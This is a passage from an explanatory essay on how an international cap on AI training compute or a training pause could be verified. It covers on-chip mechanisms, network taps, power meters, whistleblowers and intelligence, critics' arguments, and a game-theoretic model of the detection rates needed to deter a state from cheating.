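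Chips could also record their work so that inspectors could compare it with what the owner had declared. Some chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which isolates data during processing. A monitor could use this to check a record without copying the model. Baker and colleagues think such mechanisms would ultimately leave the smallest margin of error, but the mechanisms would need the most work. Existing versions may not withstand tampering by a determined government, and some older chips might need replacing. Each country would also have to trust chips that the other's companies may have designed.

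### Monitoring power and networks

Devices outside the chips avoid some of these problems because both governments can examine them and add them to existing equipment. A network tap would copy the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work. This data could include the model itself, so the tap would have to analyse it in a sealed unit and report only whether it matched the declared work.

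Power meters would reveal less, giving only an estimate of how much computing a site could have done. Inspectors would compare this estimate with the owner's list of jobs. They would check the list by rerunning a sample of the jobs on a small cluster that both sides trusted. Any computing the list did not account for could have gone into a secret run.

The margin of error in a data centre's accounts of its computation grows with the size of the site, as it does in the accounts of a large plutonium plant. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. If its accounts were accurate to 2%, inspectors could miss 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the MIRI draft's cap. They would need other evidence to enforce that cap at a site of this size.

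None of this equipment is ready to check a hostile state. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. They called a cluster that both governments would trust "a tall order", and doubted that inspectors could distinguish training from other work by power readings alone if the owner tried to mislead them.

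### Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers

Governments already know how to gather intelligence, interview staff and protect whistleblowers, so Baker and colleagues expect these methods to be available soonest. The methods could expose any kind of violation, including a hidden data centre. Interviews could also expose trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues favour narrow, confidential reporting channels. A state can spy without permission, but it may be unwilling to publish its evidence, and other countries may not believe its claims.

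Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how afraid they are. If 200 people worked on a secret training run and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it would be 87%. If fear cut each person's chance to 0.1%, it would fall to 18%. The Soviet germ weapons programme, which tens of thousands of people kept secret for years, suggests that the lower figure is more realistic for a closed state.

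Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification: features on the chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and intelligence. If each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, together they would have an 88% chance. But a government that barred inspectors would disable several layers at once, and one that frightened its scientists would weaken both interviews and whistleblowing. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as inspectors do in nuclear cases. They concede that until research advances, a state could probably get around the technical layers.

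### What the critics of 2026 added

Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. A government that fears spying restricts the data it hands over, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. AI could speed up this cycle. A rival could combine harmless-looking reports on chip use with satellite images and hiring data to infer the timing of a laboratory's experiments. It could also store the reports and analyse them later with better systems.

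Daley also draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which found that how much checking is adequate is a political judgement rather than a technical one. During the test ban debates, opponents made the assumptions most favourable to a state trying to hide an explosion in a cavity, while supporters stressed how difficult that would be. A compute cap would invite the same kind of dispute over how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly.

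The cycle is plausible, but it can be broken. New START's inspectors counted warheads without seeing their design. Daley wants similar checks for AI that reveal only whether a party complied, and that let the party see what the inspectors collected and kept. He reports that researchers have reduced leakage of other information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this works against a state. He also wants joint tests before negotiating positions harden. Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test ban's monitoring system, and AI would need much shorter testing cycles.

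Dodge and Hochberg conclude that nothing that matters in AI, from chip-hours to trained models, lends itself to inspections or ceilings. One model, they write, can draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails and help to design proteins on the same day, with no change that an inspector could see. They would rely on export controls instead, citing estimates that the West's hold on the key inputs will halve in five to ten years.

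Their example, like Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism, is a stronger argument against limits on how people use AI than against a cap on training. Their alternative also requires governments to know where chips go, and they admit that nobody polices this rigorously enough today. Export controls don't need China's consent, but they don't show Washington what China does with the chips it already has.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by two scientists at an American national laboratory, argues that no measurement can yet show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, such as the neutron readings that distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a legal one. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap would not need to predict harm, because they would only count operations.

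### How quickly inspectors must catch a breach

The IAEA can keep its target for detecting a loss of separated plutonium at one month because the time a state needs to make a bomb from it hardly changes. The equivalent time in AI would shrink every month an agreement lasted, as it does in Gan's model of a pause between a leader and a follower.

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If both countries pause and the follower then cheats, it gains quickly at first by copying what the leader already knows, which closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. Copying slows as the gap narrows, so the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. Closing the last part of the gap depends on its own research, and therefore on its chips.

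In the model, compute quadruples every year, which doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause therefore needs only 8.6 months. If inspectors take ten months to discover a secret project, they would discover one that began at the start of the pause with two months to spare, but one that began a year later six weeks too late.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. In the main example, each country values a lasting pause at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret breakout at 3.2. A country that the other catches in time ends up in an open race. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay when

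3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q* ≤ 2.5

which means that *q* must be at least 32%. If findings arrive at a rate of *m* per month and the follower needs *w* months to catch up, *q* equals 1 − e^(−*mw*), so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. Halving the catch-up time therefore doubles the monitoring needed. Each country pays 27*m* for monitoring, and will pay no more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time, *w* (months) | Monitoring needed, *m* | Cost to each country | Below the gain of 1.5? |
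|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the catch-up time is 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. The agreement lasts only 14.8 months if the leader needs one month to restart its own programme, and 10.9 months if it needs two. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so at this monitoring cost the two could not sustain an agreement even at the start.

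A 32% chance of detection is a low standard, because a government that tried to break out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would require an *m* of about 0.19, which would cost each country 5.2, more than three times the gain. The agreement in Gan's example works only against a government that weighs the risks as the model assumes. The monitoring cost also leaves out the secrets that inspections reveal, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

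Other assumptions may overstate the urgency. Gan treats the moment a follower overtakes the paused leader as decisive. In the same model, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts even if it paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated, because its research is much faster. The shrinking window matters most if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for example if a country could use it to attack.

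Negotiators could respond by requiring faster detection each year or by ending the pause sooner. They could also limit the production of advanced chips, which come from a few factories that are much easier to watch than the data centres they supply.
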